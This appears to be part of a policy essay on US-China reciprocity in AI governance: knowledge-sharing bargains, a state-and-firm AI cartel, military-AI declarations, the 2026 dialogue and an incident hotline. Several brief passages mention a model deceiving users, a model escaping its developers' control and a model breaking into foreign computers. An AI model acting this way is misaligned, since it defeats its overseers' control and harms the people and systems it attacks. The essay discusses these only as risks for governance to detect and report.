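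Now suppose the leader shares enough of its discoveries each year to keep the laggard one year behind. If the leader stopped paying or sharing, the two would race, and the leader would get 4 a year and the laggard 2. Under the deal the leader keeps 6 and the laggard gets 4, so both prefer to honour it. The leader's promise is believable because sharing preserves the laggard's ability to race.

Nuclear diplomacy offers a partial precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that forgo nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their facilities. But the recipients were not close rivals of the superpowers, and they received civilian technology rather than weapons. Even so, India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful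 use.

With AI, useful knowledge is harder to separate from dangerous knowledge, since a method that makes a model better at medical research may also make it better at designing weapons. The recipient would notice at once if the leader stopped sharing, but might not notice if the leader held back its most important discovery. The recipient could resume the race only if it had the chips to use what it had learned.

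American policy currently works against such a bargain. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own. If he is right about the gap, Beijing has good reason to doubt any American promise of future generosity, because it could do little if Washington broke that promise.

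Sharing safety methods is much easier, and the two governments have discussed it. A test that shows whether a model tries to deceive its users helps both countries if both apply it. Sharing such methods lowers the danger of a race, but it does little to help the weaker side stay competitive, so it would not solve the commitment problem in Stafford and Trager's model.

### A cartel of states and companies

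The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have proposed an AI cartel that would include both states and firms. In an ordinary cartel, companies agree to limit sales so that they all earn more, although each could gain for a while by breaking the agreement. Members of the AI cartel would have to accept limits on how fast or how far they develop the technology.

Including companies makes cheating easier to detect than it is under an agreement between governments alone. Private developers often learn about each other's projects before any intelligence agency does, through suppliers, customers and staff who change jobs, and they would have a commercial reason to report a cheat. Their governments could punish a company that broke the rules, for example by taking away its contracts or its licence to operate.

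The disadvantage is that a cartel becomes harder to sustain as it grows. In the textbook case, n companies sell the same product and share a profit of 1 each round. A company that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and after that competition leaves everyone with nothing. Staying in the cartel is worthwhile if

1/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

A cartel with two members needs a δ of 0.5, one with five needs 0.8 and one with ten needs 0.9. Real cartels also have to deal with small-scale cheating. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, have often exceeded their production quotas.

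Control over chips could make cheating less attractive. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. If they belonged to the cartel, they could stop supplying a member that broke the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend related controls for a different purpose, to keep AI chips away from terrorists. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use built-in features that reveal a chip's location. The same records could help a cartel find secret data centres.

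A supplier cannot take back chips it has already delivered, and the threat to stop deliveries would weaken as China built up its own industry. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to develop their own chips. A cartel formed while both countries depended on the same suppliers would be easier to enforce than one formed ten years later.

A stable cartel could still be unsafe, because its members could agree to keep new competitors out and prices high while spending very little on safety. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on limiting output, so American companies would need an exemption or a government programme that compelled them to take part. The government could make an exemption conditional on safety tests that outsiders could check.

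### What governments have promised

Actual agreements are much more modest than these proposals. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement was valuable because China had not said this jointly with the United States before. But it did not provide for inspections, and neither side could easily tell whether the other was following it.

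Wider declarations on military AI have not brought China and the United States closer to agreement. In February 2023 both joined a general call to action at a conference in The Hague. That month the United States also launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states endorsed but China did not. When the conference met in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, again without China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, and neither China nor the United States did.

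These declarations may influence how armed forces write their own rules, but they are a weak basis for reciprocity because they do not define a breach or specify a response to one. Broader rules are unlikely soon. At the November 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

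Direct talks between the two governments have made more progress. China's Ministry of Commerce said in September 2026 that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

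According to statements from both governments the next day, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of the AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump's officials use "super intelligence" as a general name for AI, so the different titles do not necessarily mean that the two sides expected to discuss different things.

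The two sides left the most important details for November. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, they still had to agree on a shared definition of a major risk, on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what would happen if one side failed to report. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said there had been too little time in September to settle specific questions.

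Bessent expected the Shenzhen dialogue to cover shared testing methods and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before Trump and Xi met there, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

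Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The next day Bessent announced that they had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

It is unclear whether the planned round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent did not mention it in his remarks after the summit. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have published a result.

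The new promise about military AI is vague. In remarks quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first statement would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

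### Whether reciprocity could grow from these steps

Reciprocity needs acts that the other side can see and that happen often enough for each to answer the other. The steps so far differ a great deal in this respect:

| Act | Can the other side see it? | How often does it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Attending a round of talks | Yes | As often as the two sides schedule one |
| Sharing a testing method | Yes, but not whether developers use it | At each round, if both agree |
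| Reporting an incident | Yes, but a missing report may go unnoticed | Whenever a serious incident occurs |
| Keeping humans in control of military decisions | Hardly at all | Constantly |

The promise about human control has the highest stakes and is the hardest to check. A visiting officer could watch a general approve an order without learning whether the general had time to question the machine's advice, or whether software could issue the order without approval. The promise may still be useful, because each side has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war. But neither could tell whether the other was keeping it, so reciprocity would do little to enforce it.

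The incident channel is more promising, provided the two sides set a low threshold for reports. Suppose serious incidents occur at random and an honest state would have one to report every two years on average. That state would have a 61 percent chance of having nothing to report in a given year, so a year of silence is almost no evidence of concealment. If the threshold were low enough that an honest state would average four reports a year, the chance of a silent year would be only 2 percent, and silence would be good reason for suspicion.

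A low threshold would also give both sides practice when little was at stake. Officials would learn whom to call and how much the other side was willing to disclose. As with other minor agreements, though, good conduct over small incidents might be a poor guide to conduct in a large one. A government whose most advanced model had escaped its control might fear that an honest report would reveal a secret project or invite an attack. If China believed that the United States had adopted the logic of MAIM, it would have a strong reason not to report the incidents that matter most.

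Some incidents would be discovered even if neither government reported them. If a Chinese model broke into computers in other countries, American companies might discover it, and Washington could check whether Beijing had sent a warning. Such cases would let each side verify the other's honesty without an inspector. The two governments could create more of these checks by reporting minor incidents that outside researchers already knew about.

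Experience with other channels suggests that a hotline is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American Secretary of Defense. China had suspended several military talks the previous August in protest at US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. When governments reciprocate by withholding communication, they can close a channel just when both sides need it.

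The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a better model. American and Soviet warships had been manoeuvring dangerously close together, so the agreement set rules for such encounters, and naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents and complaints. Ships met often, and both crews could see what had happened. AI incidents are less visible, but a yearly review would give each side a regular occasion to ask about unexplained events and answer for its own.

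Even a channel that worked perfectly would not restrain development. Abiri observes that an incident alert is useful only after something has gone wrong, and argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Suppose both governments required developers to complete an agreed set of tests before release, and exchanged the results. Each government could then check, at every release, whether the other had kept its word. A state that skipped the tests would gain a few weeks at most, and its rival could skip them on its own next release in response.

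That arrangement would meet all three requirements for products that companies release to the public. It would not cover models that a laboratory or an army keeps for its own use, which are the most likely to give a state a hidden lead. The two governments could extend it to those models only by accepting some outside access to their most secret work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could begin with the simpler question of who will answer the incident line.
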